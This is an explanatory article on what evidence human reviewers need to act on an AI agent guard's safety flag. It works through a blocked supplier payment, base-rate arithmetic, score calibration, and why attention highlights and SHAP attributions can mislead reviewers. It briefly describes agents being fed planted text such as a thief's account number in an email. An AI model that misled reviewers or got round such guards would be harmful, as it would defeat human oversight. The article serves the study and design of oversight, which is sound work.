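# What evidence a human reviewer needs to act on an AI safety flag

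## What does a reviewer have to decide when a guard blocks an action?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks in other software, such as sending emails, editing files, running commands or paying bills. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can plant misleading text in the emails and web pages that agents read. Companies that run agents therefore often add a guard, an automated system that scores each proposed action and then allows, flags or blocks it. A flag signals that an action may be unsafe. It either sends the action to a reviewer, the person who decides whether it may go ahead, or blocks it until someone decides. How well this works depends on the evidence the reviewer has.

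### The path of a blocked payment

Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a supplier. The agent searches the mailbox, finds an account number in an email, and proposes a transfer of $4,800 to that account. The proposal is a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, which here contains the amount and the account number. The guard processes the tool call, perhaps along with some of the conversation before it, and returns a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is above the company's threshold, so the software blocks the transfer and sends it to a reviewer. The payment system executes the transfer only if the reviewer approves it.

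Real products work much like this. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's tools, describes how a run pauses for approval. Instead of executing the tool, the run records an interruption and returns the pending actions with a saved state. The developer's application approves or rejects each action, and the same run resumes from that state. The state can be stored in the meantime, so nobody has to answer within seconds. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to give the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it, and to keep the action blocked if the review times out.

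A reviewer can judge only the actions a guard has stopped, so the guard's position matters too. In OpenAI's kit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Both could miss a payment proposed by an agent in the middle, so the guide recommends a check right beside the tool that moves the money.

### Three separate questions

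A reviewer who opens the blocked transfer may wonder why the guard blocked it, whether the block was correct, and whether the $4,800 should be sent. Because these questions sound alike, a reviewer can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

Why the guard fired depends on how the guard works. The account number may have raised the score, or the word "urgent" in the email may have. Whether the guard was right depends on facts outside the guard. If a thief controls the account, the guard was right, whatever raised the score. Whether to send the money also depends on the company's debts, its rules, and the consequences of a mistake in either direction.

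These questions can have different answers. A guard that reacts to the word "urgent" has a poor reason for blocking a transfer, but the account may still belong to a thief. If the account is genuine, the guard was wrong, but the transfer should still stay blocked if somebody already paid the same invoice on Tuesday. Less obviously, the reviewer should sometimes uphold a block even when the guard is probably wrong. This is the normal case, and explaining why takes some arithmetic.

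### How much evidence an approval needs

Suppose the company's agents propose 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The share of harmful actions before any check, here 1%, is called the base rate. The guard catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions and also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, an error rate of roughly 5%. The reviewer therefore receives about 59 flags, of which only 9, or about 15%, are right. Most of the guard's flags are wrong, even though it looks accurate by most standards, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. The guard still makes the reviewer's job manageable by reducing 1,000 cases to about 59. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a person would defeat the purpose of oversight.

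Even when a flag has an 85% chance of being a false alarm, blocking can be the better choice if a wrong approval costs much more than a wrong block. Suppose it costs 20 times as much. For the transfer, a wrong approval would lose $4,800 permanently, while a wrong block would cost $240 in late fees, staff time and a supplier's annoyance. If p is the probability that the action is harmful and a wrong block costs one unit, approving costs 20p on average and blocking costs 1 − p. Approving is cheaper only when 20p < 1 − p. The odds of harm, p/(1 − p), must therefore be below 1 to 20, which is a probability of a little under 5%.

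The reviewer starts from odds of 9 to 50. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any new evidence on them:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if harmful ÷ chance of this evidence if harmless)

Lowering the odds from 9/50 (0.18) to 1/20 (0.05) means dividing them by 3.6, so the evidence has to be at least 3.6 times likelier to appear for a harmless flagged action than for a harmful one. The same test can be applied to any explanation on the reviewer's screen. An explanation may be interesting, reassuring, or correct about the guard and still leave the odds above 1/20.

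In the first of two examples, again with invented numbers, the reviewer compares the account number with the supplier's record. Suppose it matches for 80% of harmless flagged payments and for 5% of harmful ones, since thieves occasionally get into the records too. A match is then 16 times as likely for a harmless payment as for a harmful one. It lowers the odds of harm to about 1 to 89, so the reviewer can approve the payment.

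In the other, the screen highlights the words that supposedly produced the score. Suppose the highlight covers the account number in 90% of harmful cases and 75% of harmless ones. A highlight somewhere else is then 2.5 times as likely for a harmless payment as for a harmful one (25% against 10%). This is evidence for approval, but it only lowers the odds of harm to about 1 to 14, so the right decision is still to block. A highlight on the account number raises the odds, so blocking is right in that case too. The highlight therefore has no value for this decision, and a reviewer who approves because of it does worse than one who never looks at it.

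| How the reviewer decides on the 59 flags | Harmful actions approved | Unsafe approval rate | Harmless actions left blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Approves everything | 9 | 100% | 0 | 180 |
| Approves when the highlight misses the account number | 0.9 | 10% | 37.5 | 55.5 |
| Approves when the account matches the record | 0.45 | 5% | 10 | 19 |

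The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that reviewers approve, counted here among the flagged ones. Blocking everything brings the rate to zero, so it means little without the number of harmless actions left blocked. Once the guard has blocked an action, a reviewer can't make that action any safer. The reviewer can release harmless work, but may also release something harmful. The tenth harmful action, which the guard missed, never reaches the reviewer, so no improvement to the review screen will catch it.

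The bar of 3.6 is the starting odds multiplied by how many times as bad a wrong approval is as a wrong block, so it changes with those assumptions. If a wrong approval were only 5 times as bad, the bar would be 0.9, and the reviewer could approve an average flagged action without looking at any evidence. At 100 times, the bar would be 18. The likelihoods also have to come from *flagged* actions. A suspicious phrase may be far more common in harmful actions than in harmless ones, but if the guard already reacts to that phrase, most of the harmless actions that reach the reviewer will contain it too. This problem especially affects explanations computed from the guard's own input, because much of what they show already contributed to the flag.

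### What a score of 0.91 means

The guard's score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of harm only if the guard is well calibrated on the company's own traffic, so that about 91% of the actions scoring near 0.91 there turn out to be harmful. A guard calibrated on one mix of cases may not be calibrated on another. Suppose the guard's developers calibrated it on examples of which half were harmful. Among those examples, a score of 0.91 corresponds to odds of harm of about 10 to 1. Since the odds started even, the score multiplies them by about 10. In the company's traffic, the odds of harm start at 1 to 99, so the same score raises them to about 10 to 99, a probability of roughly 9%. This assumes that harmful and harmless actions each look the way they did in the developers' examples, which may not be true.

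Some guards' scores rank actions by suspicion and are not probabilities in any setting. A score of 0.91 means only that the guard rated the action more suspicious than one scored 0.80. A record of how many past flags with similar scores were harmful would show what a score means. That figure can replace the 9 to 50, which is an average over all flags. If 91% of such flags were harmful, then to approve an action, a reviewer would need evidence about 200 times likelier for a harmless action than for a harmful one, and hardly anything on a screen is that strong.

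### The kinds of evidence a reviewer may get

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. The cues have to be available, and the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly. To step in, the person then needs authority and a workable way to do it. Two broad kinds of cues are available for the blocked transfer.

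Some of the evidence a reviewer may see is about the guard. The simplest is its score. Highlighted words often come from attention weights. A transformer, the type of model behind most language models, repeatedly mixes information from the pieces of text in its input (tokens), and an attention weight is the share that one token's content receives in the mix. A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides the model's output among the parts of its input. For example, it might attribute part of a 0.91 score to the account number and part to the word "urgent". The best-known kind, which includes the popular SHAP method, uses Shapley values, where each feature gets its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which features could be added. A guard built on a language model may also write a reason in a sentence or two.

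Other cues are about the action: the exact payee, amount and account number, and the user's instruction. The history covers what the agent read and did before it proposed the transfer, and perhaps earlier payments to the same supplier. Provenance is the record of where a value or file came from and what was done to it. Here it would show that the account number came from an email, not the supplier file.

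Evidence about the guard directly helps a reviewer work out why it fired. Using that evidence to decide whether to pay takes a further inference, which depends on how faithful the explanation is, meaning how well it matches what the model relied on. A plausible explanation is one that convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. For example, highlighting the account number is plausible because a careful clerk would look there first, but it is unfaithful if the word "urgent" produced the score. A faithful explanation can also look broken if the model relied on something silly.

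An explanation of the guard could easily meet the standard in one way, by discrediting the flag. Suppose the guard fired solely because of the email's footer, and the footer has nothing to do with harm. The flag then carries no information, the odds return to 10 to 990, where they were before the guard ran, and the reviewer should approve the action. This is probably the best argument for showing reviewers such explanations, but it requires the explanation to be faithful. If the account number drove the score and the display points to the footer anyway, the reviewer releases a dangerous payment because of a display error that may not be visible. Gaube and colleagues caution that explainability does not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

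Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, further complicates the decision because the reviewer may trust either the guard or the agent too much. Too much trust in the guard leaves harmless payments blocked. Too much trust in the agent, whose proposal includes a payee, an amount and perhaps a tidy justification, lets harmful payments through, which costs 20 times as much. A plausible explanation could encourage either mistake.

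The EU's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Many agent guards will fall outside it even then, because high-risk status depends largely on the provider's intended purpose. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes recruitment, the credit scoring of individuals and safety components in the electricity supply. It has no entry for paying suppliers, and the credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect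 financial fraud. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's examples include one that flags benefit claims for a case handler to investigate. The boundary is not settled. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. According to the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the guidelines would also assess linked agentic systems as a whole when their actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a guard inside a recruitment agent might be covered along with the agent.

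## Do the words a model attends to show why it raised a flag?

Suppose the review screen for the blocked transfer shows the email with some words shaded, under the caption "What the guard focused on". The account number is dark, "urgent" is pale, and most of the rest is white. Many reviewers would take the shaded words as the guard's reasons. The shading usually comes from attention weights, which look more trustworthy than a reason written afterwards because the guard computed them while producing its score. Whether they deserve that trust depends on how the guard uses them to calculate the score.

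### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In each layer it multiplies that vector by three matrices, whose entries come from training, to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how strongly two positions connect, and the value is the content that passes between them. To update token i, the model compares the query of i with the key of every token j it can draw on:

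raw score(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) ÷ √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(raw score(i, j)) ÷ sum of exp(raw score(i, k)) over all tokens k

For example, raw scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the products.

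One such calculation is an attention head. A layer has many heads, each with its own matrices. The model combines their outputs, adds the result to the token's existing vector, and passes it through a small network to the next layer, where the process repeats. Large language models have hundreds or even thousands of heads (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). In most of these models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so a guard built on such a model usually computes its verdict at the end of the text, where it can draw on everything before.

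As an example, one head at that last position can attend to three tokens: a marker that opens the text, the account number, and "urgent". To keep the arithmetic short, each token's value is a single number, which is how much the token would raise the guard's suspicion score if it received all of the head's attention.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Total if the token is absent |
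|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.67 |
| Account number | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| "urgent" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The products add up to 0.57. The opening marker gets 70% of the attention but contributes only 12% of the total, less than either of the other tokens. The account number contributes 70% of the total with 20% of the attention. A display that shades tokens by attention weight would make the marker darkest.

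In the last column, removing the marker nearly triples the total, because the softmax shares the marker's weight between the other two tokens. The marker adds the least to the sum, but its presence lowers the sum by more than either of the other tokens raises it. The product and the effect of removal are both reasonable measures of how much a token matters. The attention weights rank the tokens differently from the products. They match the order of the removal effects by size, but they can't show that the marker lowers the total while the other two tokens raise it.

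### From thousands of weights to a few shaded words

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 attention weights from the last position to each token. A designer typically averages these into one number per token and highlights the tokens with the highest averages. This treats all heads as equally important. Suppose one head out of ten gives the account number a weight of 0.9 and the other nine give it 0.02. The account number's average is about 0.11 whether that one head determines the verdict or has no effect on it.

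In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show how much attention heads can differ. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, for the shortest field goal in a report of a football game, and it answered with the distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those numbers in the report, while two heads in other layers put high weights on seemingly unrelated words. When the researchers averaged all the heads, an arbitrary-looking token scored highest.

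Converting the weights to colours can lose more information. If the display divides every weight by the largest one, the darkest word is always fully dark, so a largest weight of 0.03 can look as decisive as one of 0.7.

Shading words by attention can also mislead a reviewer whatever colours are used. After a few layers, the vector at the position of the account number also contains content from the words around it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out in *Staying True to Your Word* that an attention weight belongs to the word in context, not to the word alone. The account number is still the word that gets shaded, even if the information the model took from that position came mostly from the phrase "our new bank details" before it.

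### The dispute over smaller models

Researchers argued about these displays well before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Recurrent networks process a text word by word and keep a running summary. The ones in the study classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence followed from another. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

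One of the other measures was the gradient, which is how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. Kendall's tau measures how well the attention and gradient rankings of the words agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts, and it did not exceed 0.47 for any task. In a much simpler network that hardly mixed the words before the attention layer, the movie-review average rose to about 0.65, so the mixing probably caused much of the disagreement.

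Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the change in the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative movie review, shuffling typically changed the output by only 0.006, even though the highest original weight was on "waste", a word that seems to explain the prediction. A very different set of weights, centred on "was", gave the same prediction. In some cases, such as hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes, shuffling did change the prediction a lot, perhaps because a few words are decisive there. A guard that looks for a few telltale strings might behave more like this than like the movie reviews.

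Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative weights did not come from any working model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computed them and adjusted them separately for each text. A 179-word movie review has 179 weights to adjust and only one number, the prediction, to preserve, so a search is likely to find alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the weights usually differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

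They also gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) was 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative weights and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. On the two news datasets, however, replacing attention with equal weights lowered the original network's F1 by less than 0.01. The network hardly needed attention for those datasets, so attention can't explain much of what it did there.

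Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to be. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that "Existence does not entail Exclusivity", meaning that a second explanation does not make the one shown false. This is a good defence if an explanation only has to be plausible, but it helps a reviewer much less. The reviewer sees one set of shaded words and wants to know whether the flag depends on them, which is a question about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised caution on that question to anyone looking for one true account of a prediction.

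Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more direct test. They removed one item by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the others, then checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, which counts in favour of attention. But with their main type of network, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases, even though the final attention layer typically covered ten sentences or fewer. They then removed items in ranked order until the decision changed. In every network that mixed words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

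Deleting the word itself also had little effect. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) found that deleting the most attended token changed only 5% to 8% of decisions on average, in tests that included the early transformer BERT. The deleted word may still have mattered, because a text can contain several signals that are each enough for the decision.

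### A shaded word may have lowered the score

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word pushed the guard towards a flag or away from one. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the feature with the highest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as it should if the feature supported that answer. Confidence rose in 31% of cases for restaurant and business reviews, 28% for news topics and 40% for questions about images. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, such rises fell to 2%, 3% and 6% of cases. They were generally more common in models with more layers.

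The opening marker in the table above fails this test, since the total rises without it. A more harmful case would be an email with the phrase "as agreed in our contract". Suppose the phrase lowers the guard's score, which would have been 0.97 without it. The screen shades the phrase, so the reviewer concludes that the guard blocked the payment because of the contract. That seems like a silly reason, and the reviewer approves the transfer.

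A faithful display may also be of little help to people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested heat maps on the recognition of birds in photographs, a task they chose because earlier studies had found that heat maps for it match what the model relies on. They divided 180 people into nine groups. The five groups that saw heat maps were not significantly better than the group without explanations at predicting when the classifier would be right or wrong. Despite the paper's title, the maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, not from a transformer's attention weights, so the result bears on highlighting in general.

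### Tokens that absorb attention

Most of these experiments used recurrent networks or early transformers, and their percentages do not carry over to a guard built on a recent language model. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) also noted in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that high weights sometimes fall on commas, full stops and separator markers. This normally happens in large language models, where researchers call tokens that draw a lot of attention but carry little meaning "attention sinks".

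*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks. It reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of the heads. Other sinks include delimiters and words with weak meaning. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), almost 80% of the attention went to the marker that opens the text.

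A common explanation for the weight on the first token is that softmax weights have to sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a convenient place because every later token can draw on it, while it never takes in content from them. Barbero and colleagues studied one head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. The rest of the time, it puts its weight on the opening marker, whose value vector is the smallest of those they compared. Multiplying a large weight by such a small vector gives almost nothing, so the head is in effect switched off. They argue that this helps by keeping a deep model from blending all its tokens together. When they removed the marker, the effect of changing a single word spread much further through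 the model.

If a designer leaves the first token out of the display, the next delimiter or filler word may become the darkest. The location of sinks also depends on the type of model. In diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, sinks move around and often fall on white space or placeholder tokens, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). Hiding sinks might also hide something the verdict depends on. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, cites recent evidence that the sink holds structured information about the whole input and shapes the output.

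For the blocked transfer, this matters most when the shading is darkest on the email's footer and so seems to discredit the flag. A footer is full of line breaks, separators and stock phrases, and tokens like these absorb attention even in a guard that works well. Dark shading there is therefore very weak evidence that the footer caused the flag.

### Newer tests on language models

Two studies from 2026 compared attention with what language models then did. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. Where the model was most inclined to use the word anyway, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Someone looking at these averages could not have told which runs had gone wrong. The study describes attention as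 a routing signal, which does not show that the model used the information. If a company's policy tells the guard not to allow payments to new accounts, shading that marks attention to that sentence would not establish that the guard applied it.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five texts inserted into the context of a language model whose behaviour had broken down. Only one text changed the model's behaviour, and it was not the one that attracted the most attention. Texts with more surprising wording attracted more attention. The comparison had only 36 matched cases and measured attention in a single layer. Still, an attacker can easily add unusual wording to an email, so it would be worth knowing whether such wording also attracts attention in guards.

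### Using attention as raw material

The weights do contain information, and the difficulty is knowing which heads to listen to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed a method, AT2, that learns this from experiments. They took 2,000 examples and, for each of them, removed random parts of the input 32 times and measured how the probability of the model's output changed. From these 64,000 runs they learned one coefficient per head, so that a weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of a removal:

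influence of a passage = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head × attention from the output to the passage)

A head whose attention does little to predict these effects gets a coefficient near zero. The training takes a lot of computation, but the company does it only once per model. Tracing a new output then takes less than half the time of one ordinary run of the model, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with at most 8 billion parameters, by deleting the passages it ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the original output fell. AT2 performed about as well as methods that need dozens of removals for every new output, and better than plain averaging, which did badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

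Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, answers to questions and a reasoning model's responses, not on guards' verdicts. A company that wants to use such a method would have to repeat the deletion test on its own guard and flags. It would also need access to the guard's internal calculations, which a vendor that sells the guard as an online service may not provide. The method estimates which passages influenced an output, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish from whether a passage supports it. AT2 could perhaps trace the account number in the agent's proposal back to the email, but it would not show whether anyone had authorised a payment to that account.

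### What a reviewer can conclude from a shaded word

If the account number is dark on the screen, the reviewer can conclude that it was part of the guard's input and that at least some attention heads drew on its position. That rules out a few simple faults, such as software that cut off the email before the number. The reviewer might also reasonably respond to the shading by comparing the number with the supplier's record, but the evidence would then come from the comparison.

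The shading does not show that the number raised the score, that the score would be lower without the number, or that the unshaded words had no effect. It also gives no information about who owns the account.

A company could still use the shading as a statistical cue without assuming that it shows why the guard raised a flag. It would have to count, across many past flags with known outcomes, how often the shading fell on the account number in harmful and in harmless cases. The highlight in the earlier invented example was too weak a cue to justify approval, but a better display might be strong enough. The company would have to repeat the count whenever it changed the guard, because a new version may spread its attention differently while giving nearly the same scores.

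When a flag is doubtful, the reviewer can learn more by running the guard again. If the reviewer suspects the footer, the software can delete it and rescore the transfer. A fall from 0.91 to 0.10 would be much better evidence that the flag depended on the footer than any amount of shading, although the deletion may also produce an email unlike those the guard normally handles. If the score stays at 0.91, the footer wasn't necessary for the flag, but it may still have contributed. For example, the account number and the word "urgent" might each be enough to trigger the flag, so deleting either one alone would leave the score unchanged. To detect this, the software has to delete words together as well as one at a time, which is the idea behind Shapley values.

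## What does a Shapley attribution say about a flag, and how stable is it?

Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 for cooperative games, where a group's earnings depend on its members. Each player's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. When a developer applies the method to a guard, the features of the proposed action are the players and the guard's score is the earnings.

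### Sharing out a score of 0.91

Suppose the guard looks at only two features of the $4,800 transfer: the recipient is new, and the amount is unusual for this company. Running the guard on all four combinations gives these scores:

| | Usual amount | Unusual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Known recipient | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New recipient | 0.15 | 0.91 |

The calculation starts from 0.05, the score with neither feature. Adding the new recipient first raises the score by 0.10, and adding the unusual amount then raises it by 0.76. In the other order, the amount adds 0.05 and the recipient adds 0.81. The recipient's Shapley value is the average of 0.10 and 0.81, which is 0.455. The amount's value is the average of 0.76 and 0.05, which is 0.405. The two values sum to 0.86, the difference between the starting score of 0.05 and the score of 0.91 with both features.

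With n features, the general formula is:

value of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i is added to S.

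The formula is appealing largely because it has been proved to be the only one that meets four conditions, which *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) lists in its defence of the method. The values must add up to the whole difference in score (completeness). Two features that contribute equally to every set must get equal values (symmetry), and a feature that never changes anything must get zero (dummy). If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's value must be the sum of its values in those two (linearity). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this result to machine learning under the name SHAP. It showed that, among explanations that write a score as a starting value plus one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy a similar list of conditions.

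### Two bars and what they hide

On their own, the two features add only 0.10 and 0.05 to the score. The remaining 0.71 appears only when both are present, and the formula gives each feature half of it, which brings their attributions to 0.455 and 0.405. If the company's threshold is 0.4, neither feature alone would have raised a flag. But a review screen shows the attributions as two bars of nearly equal length, and a reviewer could easily take them for two separate grounds for suspicion, each worth about half the score.

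Another guard might score 0.05 for neither feature, 0.505 for a new recipient alone, 0.455 for an unusual amount alone, and 0.91 for both. Its bars would be identical to the first guard's, although it would flag either feature without the other. The difference matters if the reviewer discovers that the "new" recipient is an old supplier that has changed its name. Correcting the recipient lowers the first guard's score to 0.10 and removes the flag, but the second guard still scores 0.455 and blocks the payment. A reviewer could see this from the four scores but could not work it out from the two bars.

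### What "absent" means

In the table above, a feature was absent when the payment had a known recipient or a usual amount, but absence could have been defined differently. A guard can't score a payment with no recipient, so something has to take the recipient's place. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) explains that a model takes complete inputs, so it does not come with a score for each subset of features, and that researchers have not agreed on how to define one. The reference case, the input or set of inputs that stands for a feature being absent, makes it possible to compute that score.

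If the reference case is instead a normal-sized payment to a new recipient, the starting score is 0.15. The recipient is the same in the reference case and the actual payment, so its value is 0. The amount's value is 0.91 − 0.15 = 0.76. The guard, the action and the score are unchanged, but only one of the two bars remains.

Both sets of numbers are correct. One compares the transfer with a routine payment to a regular supplier, and the other with a routine payment to somebody new. Unless the screen shows which reference case was used, a reviewer may take the missing bar to mean that the recipient had no effect on the guard's score. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on how v(S) is defined.

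A developer can also average over many reference cases. Suppose the company has records of 100 past payments: 90 ordinary, 6 of usual size to new recipients, 3 of unusual size to known recipients, and 1 with both features. The marginal formulation fills in an absent feature from any past payment, chosen at random, while the conditional formulation chooses only among past payments that match the features already present.

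| Reference | Value of new recipient | Value of unusual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount, known recipient | 0.455 | 0.405 |
| Usual amount, new recipient | 0 | 0.76 |
| 100 past payments, marginal | 0.434 | 0.410 |
| 100 past payments, conditional | 0.400 | 0.444 |

The last two rows use the same guard, payment and records but rank the features differently. In these records, one in four payments of unusual size went to a new recipient, compared with 7 in 100 payments overall. Knowing that the amount is unusual therefore makes a new recipient more likely, and the conditional formulation credits the amount for that.

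*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises a long-running dispute over whether Shapley attributions should use the marginal or the conditional approach. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal approach for almost every use, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional approach for managing risk. They object that the marginal one tests the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as a $90,000 invoice for a monthly phone bill. The two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

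The case against conditional Shapley values seems stronger for a reviewer who wants to know why a guard fired. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe a model that uses a number y and ignores a second number x. In the data, x is 5 only when y is 5, so learning x reveals y, and conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between them. They also fitted a simple model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional values gave all seven some credit. Using a single fixed reference case instead gave the seven no credit.

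Sundararajan and Najmi point out another weakness. If each feature of a case has a value that occurs nowhere else in the records, conditional values are equal for all features, whatever the model does. This would often happen with payment data, because account numbers, invoice numbers and exact times tend to be unique. A developer can reduce the problem by counting near matches as matches, but then has to decide how close a match must be.

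A reviewer can't tell from the label "SHAP" which formulation a screen uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages but proposed estimating them as if the features were independent, which in practice gives something close to the marginal formulation.

### How software estimates the values

Calculating exact Shapley values takes 4 runs of the guard for two features, 1,024 for 10, and more than any computer could finish for the words of a 200-word email. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, therefore tests only a sample of the possible sets of features. For each run, it picks a set of features to keep, replaces the others with reference values, runs the guard and records the score. After many runs, it chooses a number for each feature so that the starting score plus the numbers of the kept features comes as close as possible to the recorded scores.

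The runs do not count equally in this fit. The weight of a set S is:

(n − 1) ÷ [ (number of sets of the same size) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

With ten features, the fit gives a set of one or nine features 70 times the weight of a set of five. It must also reproduce the scores of the empty set and the full set exactly. The fitted numbers are the Shapley values if the software runs every possible set. If it runs only a sample, they are estimates, and a second sample may give somewhat different ones.

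For the transfer, the fit gives the same 0.455 and 0.405 as before. It also predicts a score of 0.505 for a new recipient with a usual amount, but the guard's actual score is 0.15. The error of 0.355 is half of the 0.71 that the two features add only when both are present. A review screen could show this error beside the bars to warn reviewers when adding the attributions describes the guard badly.

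The absence of a feature is harder to define in text. The documentation of the open-source SHAP library describes a "masker", a function that hides chosen features and returns the altered input for the model to score. For text, the masker splits the input into tokens and hides some of them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applied this procedure to a prompt guard as a baseline for its own method. The software masked sets of tokens, measured the change in the probability of "unsafe", and added up the token values within each word. It then marked every word whose total was above a cut-off, which the researchers had tuned on examples with known answers.

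Hiding single tokens can turn one fact into another. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of "Age: 50", which becomes "Age: 0" when the 5 is hidden. Similarly, "$4,800" could become "$800", and the guard would score a smaller payment instead of one with no amount. *TabSHAP* avoids this by removing the whole field, both label and value. This works better for a tool call, which already consists of named fields, than for an email.

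Some methods hide a word by replacing it with a special mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends this, arguing that it removes the word's meaning without giving the model abnormal input. That is true for models that learned to fill in masked words. But models that write from left to right never learned to read blank or padding tokens as missing information, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Many guards are built on such models, so some of the change in their scores may be a reaction to the strange input.

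Chen and Guo replace words with neutral wording chosen by hand. They tested FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1, on a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter. The sentence scored 0.94, and their reference sentence, about a company reporting a financial statement for the year, scored −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and the phrase about the quarter −0.02. The result is easy to follow because someone wrote a sensible reference. A company could do the same for payments, with a template such as "pay the usual amount to the account on file", but it would need another template for every other kind of action its agents take.

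### Eight formulations compared

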